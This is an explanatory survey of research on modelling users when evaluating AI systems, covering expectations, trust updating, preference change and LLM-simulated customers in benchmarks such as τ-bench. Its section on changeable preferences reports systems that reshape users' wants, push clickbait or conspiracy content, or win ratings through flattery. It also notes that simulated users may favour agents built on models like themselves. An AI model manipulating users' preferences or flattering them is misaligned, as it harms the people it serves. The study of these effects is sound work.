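Freedman and colleagues tested several types of this mistake in simulated grid worlds, with 24 cases of each. Average regret was highest, at 2.06, for the type in the second row, where the user couldn't choose the best option and had other options that the robot didn't know about. It was 0.23 for the type in the third row, where the robot's only error was assuming too many options. The median regret was zero for every type, so the averages reflect a few cases with high regret among many harmless mistakes.

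The paper also proves that the robot's mistakes about the person's options do no harm on average in one special case. The person must make the same choice from the real options as from the ones the robot assumes, and the robot must be as likely to assume too few options as too many. Helpful and harmful mistakes then cancel out. This result is of little use to an evaluator, who will probably assume too many options more often than too few, because it is easy to forget that users overlook some of them.

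Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming the user had too many options rather than too few. In the example, this leaves the evaluator close to undecided instead of confidently wrong. When the options are drafts on a screen, the evaluator can do better by recording which ones the user scrolled to before choosing.

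## Can users' expectations be measured, and what if the interaction changes them?

A record of what a user scrolled to can show which options they saw, but not what they expected the assistant to do. The obvious way to learn what they expected is to ask them. Unlike a stated preference, a stated expectation is a prediction, so we can check it. If a user says that an AI will probably get the next question right, we can see whether it does.

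### Generalising from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to a model's other abilities. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they did not revise it. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 examples from 79 benchmark tasks.

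People's revisions were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, with ten examples in its prompt, was correct 64% of the time. According to BERT's predictions, seeing a wrong answer changes people's beliefs more often than seeing a right one (46% against 32%).

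This matters because people decide what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues therefore weight each question by how often the user would ask it:

Performance in use = Σ (share of the user's questions that are x, given the model) × (1 if the model answers x correctly, otherwise 0)

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user asks the arithmetic model only about arithmetic, but assumes the other can do all three and asks about each equally often. The arithmetic model answers every question correctly and the second model only 67%, although the second model can answer every question the arithmetic model can.

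The researchers then scored eight real models by how well BERT's estimate of people's beliefs matched what each model could do. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) when misjudging a right answer counted as much as misjudging a wrong one. It scored lowest (0.379) for a cautious user who relies on a model only when 99% sure it will be right. But the models' scores for that user hardly differed (the highest was 0.392), and the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions. This is weak evidence that more capable models mislead cautious users, and the models tested are now old.

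The survey shows that an evaluator can measure part of M_h^R, the user's model of the system, and predict how it changes. But it measured an average person's beliefs about an unnamed model after one answer. Vafa and colleagues note that individuals may differ and that people's generalisations may change as they learn more about AI.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

People also struggle to judge whether an answer is right when they can read it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, mostly with explanations. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned to their own answers. Participants couldn't see the models' probabilities.

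One comparison concerns calibration, or whether answers that someone rates at 80% are right 80% of the time. The researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and computed:

Calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone is 90% confident in half the answers and 60% confident in the other half, but only 60% of the first group and 50% of the second are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were overconfident.

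The other comparison measures discrimination, which is how often the right answer gets the higher confidence when we pick one right and one wrong answer at random. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while people's confidence was higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time.

An evaluator needs to measure both calibration and discrimination. Someone who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, when 60% are right, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell good answers from bad. A general warning about AI mistakes might improve people's calibration, but it wouldn't improve their discrimination, just as telling the owner in the milk example to trust the robot less wouldn't improve the owner's.

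Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A user model therefore has to represent how an answer looks to the user as well as how accurate it is, since the user's beliefs may not follow accuracy.

Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer. The researchers found this by selecting from judgements they had already collected, rather than by testing a system that adjusts its wording. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't get more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

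The remedy also requires systems' confidence to match their accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that newer ones were not always better calibrated, so an evaluator can't assume that improvements in models have solved this problem.

### Forecasts, memories and measured times

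Experts can misjudge an AI system even after hours of using it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use it. After the study, they estimated how much AI had helped. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the averages correspond to these times:

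| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. A user model built from their reports would predict quite well which tasks they find hard, but an evaluator who used those reports to measure the benefit of AI would wrongly conclude that it made them faster.

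The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results for 57 developers using newer tools. For the ten who had taken part in the original trial, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, partly because developers' expectations affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. The trial therefore probably missed many of the cases where AI helps most.

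Users' forecasts may still contain some information about where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 12% when developers had expected a substantial saving, compared with 6% across all tasks.

Self-reports also depend on the question. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When the survey asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One possible reason is that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not worth much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. We can't say how far off any of these answers are, because there is no measured gain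 to compare them with.

### Expectations that survive use

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed people's expectations. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A web page first described the model either accurately or as a better or worse model. Participants then used it to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

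Before using the model, people who had read a flattering description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, not the description.

People's ratings of the model rose or fell according to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of their work didn't predict these changes. We should expect some of this, because all three measures were self-reported by the same people. But it is a serious problem for anyone who compares AI products by user ratings, since advertising can raise a product's ratings, or lower them by promising too much.

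The descriptions also changed what people did. On the acronym task, people with an oversold model submitted text much closer to the model's wording than people with an undersold one did. So even a user model that only predicts behaviour needs to include what the user has heard about the system.

### A rule for beliefs and a rule for trust

To predict what a user will do in the tenth exchange, we need to know how the first nine changed their beliefs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people and a simulated AI. The AI checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. In 7,200 trials, participants either accepted its output or acted on their own judgement.

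The usual mathematical benchmark treats someone's initial belief as if it came from a number of imagined answers:

Believed accuracy = (imagined right answers + observed right answers) / (all imagined answers + all observed answers)

Suppose a user initially believes an assistant is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen 8 right answers out of 10. They then see ten answers, five of them right. The benchmark estimate falls to (8 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 65%. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark, so this user would end up at about 72.5%.

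People also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next one 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy differed between the tasks. An evaluator who tests only travel planning would miss the effect of an earlier bad experience with grammar.

The update rule also has an identifiability problem. A perfect Bayesian whose prior was equivalent to having seen 24 right answers out of 30 would also end up at (24 + 5) / (30 + 10) = 72.5%. We can't tell this person from a slow learner from one update, but the two would react differently to the next hundred answers.

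A separate rule has to turn belief into reliance. Researchers often assume that people rely on a machine when they trust it more than themselves. As a noisily rational choice, this gives:

P(rely on the AI) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (believed accuracy of the AI − believed accuracy of oneself)))

With β = 10, a user who expects to be right 70% of the time on their own relies on the AI with probability 56% if they think it is 72.5% accurate, but only 38% at 65%. A slow update can therefore change which option the user is more likely to choose. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on reliance. (Their paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. The abstract reports that it reduces reliance when beliefs stay the same, but the introduction reports no such effect.)

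A single learning rate is probably too simple. Biswas and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible errors lowered trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify. BERT's predictions in Vafa and colleagues' study also suggest that people react more often to wrong answers than to right ones. A better rule would have separate rates for good and bad experiences, estimated from the people it is meant to describe.

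Language models may not be able to supply this rule. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had six models imitate 391 people who had changed their opinions after reading Reddit comments. None of the models could reproduce people's initial opinions, and none could produce faithful updates when it started from opinions it had generated itself.

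### When the system and the user change each other

A system usually reacts to the changes it causes. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, survey mathematical models of this. The user and the system each have an internal state x, such as a taste or an estimate of that taste. They also have an input u, an output y and some random disturbance w:

- next x = f(x, u, w)
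- y = g(x, u, w)

The system and the user each take the other's output as input. A model counts as a model of interaction only if the system's output changes the user's state, which excludes any model where the user's beliefs and tastes are fixed.

In one of their examples, good videos restore a viewer's attention:

- next attention = 0.5 × attention + video quality
- watch time = video quality × attention

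Suppose a service has always shown videos of quality 1. The viewer's attention has settled at 2, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, and they watch each video for 2 minutes. The service then halves the quality. The viewer watches the next video for 1 minute and the one after that for 45 seconds, and watch time eventually settles at 30 seconds. An evaluator who measured only the first video after the change would report that watch time fell by 50%, when the lasting drop is 75%.

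Dean and colleagues describe four uses for such models. They compare models by style (the discipline a model comes from), level of detail, mathematical complexity and how well one can measure its variables. Which of these matters most depends on the use:

| Use | Purpose | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Build a simulator in which users react to the system | Enough detail to compute every reaction |
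| Monitor | Estimate how strongly a real system changes its users | Measurable variables, and a style suited to the change in question |
| Anticipate | Work out the effects of a change before making it | Simplicity, so that the cause is visible |
| Control | Design a system or a policy that prevents harm | Measurable variables, simplicity, and no reliance on exact formulas that may be wrong |

The attention model is simple and detailed enough for a simulator, but it would be hard to use for monitoring because a service can't observe attention directly.

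Most recommender-system models in the survey anticipate or control effects, and few monitor them. In some models, viewers come to prefer whatever the service recommends, while in others they turn away from it or get bored. An evaluator who chooses one of these models without data largely determines the result by that choice. Assuming that tastes stay fixed isn't a safe default either. Dean and colleagues cite a study by Leqi and colleagues that tested this assumption for one common type of recommender and found that it didn't hold.

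### Preferences that change along the way

Even a model that correctly predicts how a user will change doesn't settle whether the change is good for them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to show why. They add a variable θ for everything about the user that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ:

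P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Suppose someone learning Spanish has to write an email to a colleague in Madrid every week. One assistant coaches her while she writes, and another drafts the email for her. She starts out wanting to learn. Coaching leaves her preferences as they are, but after one week of drafts she only wants finished emails. With invented numbers, each week is worth this much:

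| Preferences | Coaching | Drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 2 | −1 |
| After a week of drafts | −2 | 4 |

Over two weeks, her initial preferences favour coaching by 4 to −2, and her later ones favour drafting by 8 to −4. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under all the preferences the user might come to have. They compare eight standards for choosing a policy. This is how each one works out for the two assistants:

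| Standard | Result over two weeks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Coaching, 4 to −2 | Ignores good reasons to change one's mind |
| Final preferences | Drafting, 8 to 4 | Rewards any influence that leaves the user satisfied |
| Current preferences in each week | Coaching, 4 to 3 | Rewards changing the user if there is time to benefit from it |
| Current preferences, looking only one step ahead | Coaching, 2 to −1 in the first week | Overlooks later harm |
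| Preferences the user would have had without the system | Coaching, if she would have kept wanting to learn | Gives the system no credit for improving on them |
| Current preferences, with no influence allowed | Coaching | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to justify the choice |
| At least as good as no system under every set | Neither assistant | Often allows only doing nothing |

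Under the final standard, we judge each assistant by the preferences its user ends up with. The coached learner still has her initial preferences, so coaching scores 4, not −4. Drafting scores 8, but under a different set of preferences, and a point may not mean the same in both sets. Halving all the numbers in the later set would not change her choices, but the assistants would then tie at 4.

Under the standard based on current preferences, the result depends on how many weeks we count. Drafting scores −1 + 4 = 3 over two weeks, against 4 for coaching, but over three weeks drafting wins by 7 to 6. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of tasks in which the user can change once and can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best possible average without it, a system that maximises current rewards over a long enough period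 will cause the change.

Looking only one step ahead would prevent this but can cause other harm. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait earns a recommender more at first but then makes users distrust it. A recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead avoids it.

Relying on initial preferences doesn't rule out harmful influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

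The last standard in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. If writing without help is worth 0 to the learner under both sets of preferences, each assistant fails because it makes her worse off under one of them. An assistant that coaches one week and drafts the other would pass, with 2 − 1 = 1 under her initial preferences and −2 + 4 = 2 under the later ones. Such a compromise doesn't always exist. In another example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who would then want more conspiracy content. Under his original preferences, doing nothing is better than any amount of such content, so doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

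### Whose preferences count?

Evaluators already use several of these standards, usually without naming them. PARADISE asked people how satisfied they were after the conversation, and so used their final preferences. A recommender that adds up clicks or watch time uses users' current preferences. Expectation Alignment uses the conditions the user had in mind when writing the reward, an initial standard. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the final standard, because people rate a reply after reading it. This could encourage flattery, since a reply that persuades the reader can get a better rating.

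Keeping beliefs separate from preferences resolves some of the conflicts. We have good reason to use the patient's later view if a true belief led them to stop wanting antibiotics for a cold, and good reason not to use Bob's if a false belief led him to want conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues' θ contains both beliefs and preferences, and they note that the same numbers can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on the situation they represent.

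This doesn't help with the Spanish learner, who hasn't discovered any new facts. She may have realised that she has better things to do than study grammar, or she may have got used to the easy option. A user model for repeated use therefore needs rules for how beliefs change and how they turn into reliance, and a stated choice of whether the user's initial or later preferences count. Data can show whether the rules are accurate, but the choice is a value judgement. An evaluator can still compute the verdict under each set of preferences and report whether the verdicts differ.

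Asking users in advance which of their preferences should count is only a partial solution, because they can change their minds about that too. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food.

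## Do simulated users lead to the same verdict as real ones?

To test how an assistant handles someone like Alice, an evaluator could describe her in a few sentences and have a language model play her. Developers now often test conversational systems this way. It costs a few cents per conversation and works for requests that nobody could write as a formula. But the evaluator still has to find out whether real users would lead to the same verdict.

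### A customer in five sentences

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of this kind, with 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model (originally the June 2023 version of GPT-4) plays the customer, and the system under test is the service agent.

One simulated customer, Mei Davis, is described in five sentences. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she is instructed to mention both requests together. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief.

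The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should process the return and mention both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. A program then computes:

Reward = (1 if the shop's database is exactly right, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent gave the required information, otherwise 0)

Like PARADISE, this requires an answer key. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until repeated test runs showed no ambiguity about the right outcome.

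The agent never sees the instruction, and the simulated customer sees neither the database nor the agent's searches. This gives the two sides different knowledge, as in a real call. The instruction states Mei's preferences, including how she trades one request against the other. It leaves out what she thinks the agent can do, how carefully she checks its work and what would make her give up. The language model simulating her fills these in, and the evaluator can't look them up.

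In one test conversation, the simulated customer accepted the agent's lamp recommendation without checking the lamp's features. The customer may have trusted the agent or not cared much about lamps, or the language model simulating the customer may have stopped following its instruction. The same ambiguity arises with the user who sent an invitation with the wrong date, although here the evaluator designed the customer.

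In Balog and Zhai's formula, a simulator supplies the probability of each interaction only as samples, so the evaluator has to run it many times. Yao and colleagues use such repeats to measure reliability. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the chance that k of those trials, picked at random, all succeeded is:

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n trials)

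An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 15/28 ≈ 54% and a pass^4 of 15/70 ≈ 21%. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, completed over 60% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Pass^k would be hard to measure with people, because they would remember the first conversation when they had the second.

### Replacing the simulated customers with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the US play the customers in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They also had 31 language models play the customers, from GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026). The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, with a success rate as high as 77.8%.

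One task, returning an air purifier, shows why. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. About 15% of people's messages contained a word like "please" or "thanks", compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

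A test that is too easy can still rank agents correctly if it raises all their scores by the same amount. But suppose agent A is good at asking for missing information and agent B isn't. With people, A might succeed 70% of the time and B 60%. With simulated customers who volunteer everything, both might reach 80%, because there is no missing information to ask for.

To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues average six scores into a User-Sim Index. Four of them cover communication style, how the user provides information, how the user handles uncertainty and questions, and reactions to errors. Each averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is:

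100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
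| Providing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Uncertainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

The first column shows how well different groups of people match each other. DeepSeek-V3.1, from August 2025, had the highest index of all the simulators. More capable models weren't consistently better at simulating users. GPT-4o mini scored 72.1, while Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

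Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote nothing like a customer, but the success rates it produced matched those from people as well as different groups of people matched each other. An evaluator who only wants success rates might reasonably choose it over DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek scores higher on the index, because the index weights all six scores equally instead of weighting them for a particular purpose.

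The behavioural scores also compare averages, so if half of real customers write short messages and half write long ones, a simulator whose customers all write medium-length messages could score perfectly on length.

Language models rated the experience more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, though it judged task success slightly more strictly than they did.

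People also often disagreed with the benchmark's verdict. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and a third of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment may be wrong. People couldn't see the database, so some probably left happy with an order that the agent had got wrong. But the benchmark accepts only one final state, and later audits found errors in its tasks. So even with real users, the verdict depends on whether we measure success by the final state of the database or by the user's judgment.

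### Too easy on average, too hard on some tasks

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had published a smaller comparison two months earlier, with a finding that seems to point the other way. They used GPT-4o as the agent and first changed only the model that played the customer:

| Model playing the customer | Released | Agent's success on 115 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
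| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 75.9% |

The difference of almost 9 points comes entirely from the simulator. A developer who updated the simulator between two tests could report the difference as an improvement in the agent.

To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They grouped the tasks by the number of runs in which the agent succeeded, from zero to five, and picked three tasks from each group. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the US. On those where it had succeeded in three of the five runs (60%), it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The simulation understated the agent's success on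 the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately hard ones.

Simulated customers can understate the agent's success on the hardest tasks and still be too easy overall. The simulated success rates average 50% by design, while the agent averaged 45.2% with people in the US. The understatement comes partly from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If the simulated rate is zero, any success with a person counts as understatement, and some tasks are in that group through bad luck. An agent that completes a task in 20% of simulated conversations has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of failing it five times in a row.

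Simulated customers also cause some failures, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and blamed the customer in 40% and 62% of them, respectively. If the language model playing the customer misreads its instructions the same way on every run, the task looks impossible, even though some people would have read them correctly. Simulated customers are more cooperative than people but also more alike, which would make most tasks easier and a few nearly hopeless.

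Matching averages can hide these differences. With participants who speak Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the simulated 50%. But its success rates at the six levels differed from the simulated rates by an average of 11.7 points, and these errors cancelled out in the overall average. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded only 39.4% of the time and the average error was 20.3 points, so the simulation was a poor stand-in for them by both measures.

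Newer models haven't solved the problem. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customers, compared with 63.6% with people. But 63.6% is also what Zhou and colleagues measured with people and a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

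### Describing a particular person

Better instructions may not fix the simulators. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, this made it less polite, as intended, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The share with dashes, which people rarely used, rose from 59% to 73%.

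Simulated users work better when the prompt describes a specific person than when it asks for more human behaviour in general. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on a maths problem or a document with one of nine assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o then played the user in each task, with or without a profile of the real person. The profile could include what the person understood, what kind of document they wanted, and habits such as how long their messages were. GPT-4o also rated the assistants.

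The table shows rank correlations with people's ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column gives the correlation when GPT-4o rated the real conversations, so only the rater was artificial.

| Task | No profile | Best profile | Real user, GPT-4o as rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Writing documents | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The simulated user with a profile added little to the damage done by the artificial rater in tutoring, but added more in writing. A simulated conversation cost about $0.10, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

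A correlation of 0.7 still allows frequent disagreement. If both sets of ratings were normally distributed, the simulation and people would agree on which of two random entries was better about 75% of the time, compared with 69% at a correlation of 0.55. The 27 entries are also group averages (each assistant at three levels of difficulty or on three types of document), and averaging removes much of the noise in single ratings that would otherwise lower the correlation.

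Dou and colleagues also extracted each profile from the conversation they wanted to reproduce. If someone complained a lot because the assistant was bad, the profile may describe a person who complains a lot. The simulated user would then give that assistant a low rating because of the profile rather than the assistant's performance.

The correlation also depends on how different the assistants are. People rated most of them about equally for help with writing, apart from the two weak Phi-3 models. Simulated users later rated 18 assistants on this task, and 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10, while Phi-3 Medium scored 5.57. Such a test can identify a bad assistant, but a difference of a few hundredths between two good ones means very little.

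Real users often disagree with each other too. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and their ratings differed by over one point out of ten in more than half of these pairs. So even a simulator that perfectly imitated one person would often give a different rating from another person.

### Training a model to be a user

Developers train ordinary chatbots to be helpful and explicit, which prepares them poorly to play an impatient customer. Some researchers therefore train models to write users' messages. Zhou and colleagues included four models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour, which scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent being tested did worse with all four than with people, but the researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following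 instructions. The success rate alone doesn't show whether a test is hard because the simulated users are realistic or because they are confused.

Phan and colleagues trained two newer models, MIMESIS-4B and MIMESIS-9B, on real conversations, some of which included people's own reports of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The models learn to write a private thought before each message, so an evaluator can read some of what τ-bench leaves hidden. But the thought is the model's guess at what such a user might think. The researchers also rewarded the models for 13 habits found in real users, such as keeping their criteria to themselves, changing their requirements along the way and not answering the agent's questions.

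The agent's success rate with purpose-trained simulators, including MIMESIS, was within 10.3 points of its rate with people, while with every off-the-shelf model it was off by at least 14.9 points. Agents trained with MIMESIS as the user also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, averaging 29.5 points versus 26.1 across nine other user simulators. No people took part in that test, so it shows only that the benefit carries over from one simulator to others.

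High realism scores also need scrutiny. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that one method scored far higher than the others on a measure of naturalness, but its developers had tuned it with the same list of behaviours that the measure uses. In most such tests, another language model judges realism. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compared one such judge's scores with the researchers' own choices between two simulated conversations. The scores matched the researchers' choices 80.5% of the time when they differed by one point, and 97.4% when they differed by at least three. Small differences in realism scores are therefore weak evidence that one simulation is more realistic than another.

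### Breaking a simulator on purpose

Researchers can check such scores by damaging a simulator in a known way and seeing whether the scores fall. In November, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this with ten faults in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They started from real sessions in which people used an agent to make things such as apps, games and designs, then had a language model play each person with a new agent.

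| Fault | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses the errors of one chosen agent |
| Inherited grudge | Stays critical because the real person disliked an earlier agent |
| Approving broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts |
| Stopping early | Leaves before checking the result |
| Telling all at once | Lists every requirement at the start |
| Wrong goal | Asks for something different |
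| Lost requirements | Forgets conditions the real person had set |
| Wrong style | Writes like someone else |
| Wrong language | Switches language after the first message |
| Helping too much | Diagnoses and fixes the agent's bugs |

The researchers adapted four existing sets of measures and counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a set reliably fell. The SimulatorArena and SWE-Together measures each detected six faults, VISTA's detected five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none.

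All four missed favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Each conversation with a biased user can look natural, so the bias only becomes visible when we compare how the same user treats different agents. This fault should worry evaluators most, because a language model simulating a user may prefer agents built on a model like itself.

Some faults in the simulated users raised their scores. VISTA's best measure for users who approve broken work ranked those users above undamaged ones about 99% of the time. Stopping early made simulated users look more realistic on several measures, because the undamaged simulator talked for longer than real people do.

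Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' measures detected all ten faults. That isn't very surprising, because the same team chose the faults and designed the measures, and even a small drop in score counted as detection. For users who stopped early, the most sensitive measure gave the sound conversation the better score only 56% of the time. Such a measure can reveal a problem in a large batch, but it is little use for identifying single bad conversations. For the five faults that misrepresent an individual user, a threshold strict enough to exclude 95% of the faulty conversations also excluded 90% of the sound ones.

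The new measures have three levels. The first asks whether simulated users rank nine agents in the same order as real users do, the second whether they behave like real users on average, and the third whether each one keeps the goal, requirements and character of the person it represents. Here are the results for six simulators on 351 real sessions:

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Average behaviour | Individual users | Overall |
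|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with profiles | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method with GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with profiles | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Luna with profiles | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

SimulatorArena's method gave the best ranking, although Claude Sonnet 5 imitated users better at the other two levels. The nine agents form 36 pairs. Assuming no ties, the published rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.67 for SimulatorArena's method and 0.44 for Sonnet 5 mean that they put 30 and 26 pairs in the right order. That four-pair lead could easily be luck, but the table still doesn't support the idea that the most lifelike simulator gives the best verdict.

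MIMESIS-9B came last, despite leading most of the comparisons in its own paper. The tasks here were longer and different from those it had trained on. It also received only a goal and the agent's messages, whereas the researchers' own simulators could use a fuller profile as well. A model that imitates customers well may be poor at imitating people who commission an app.

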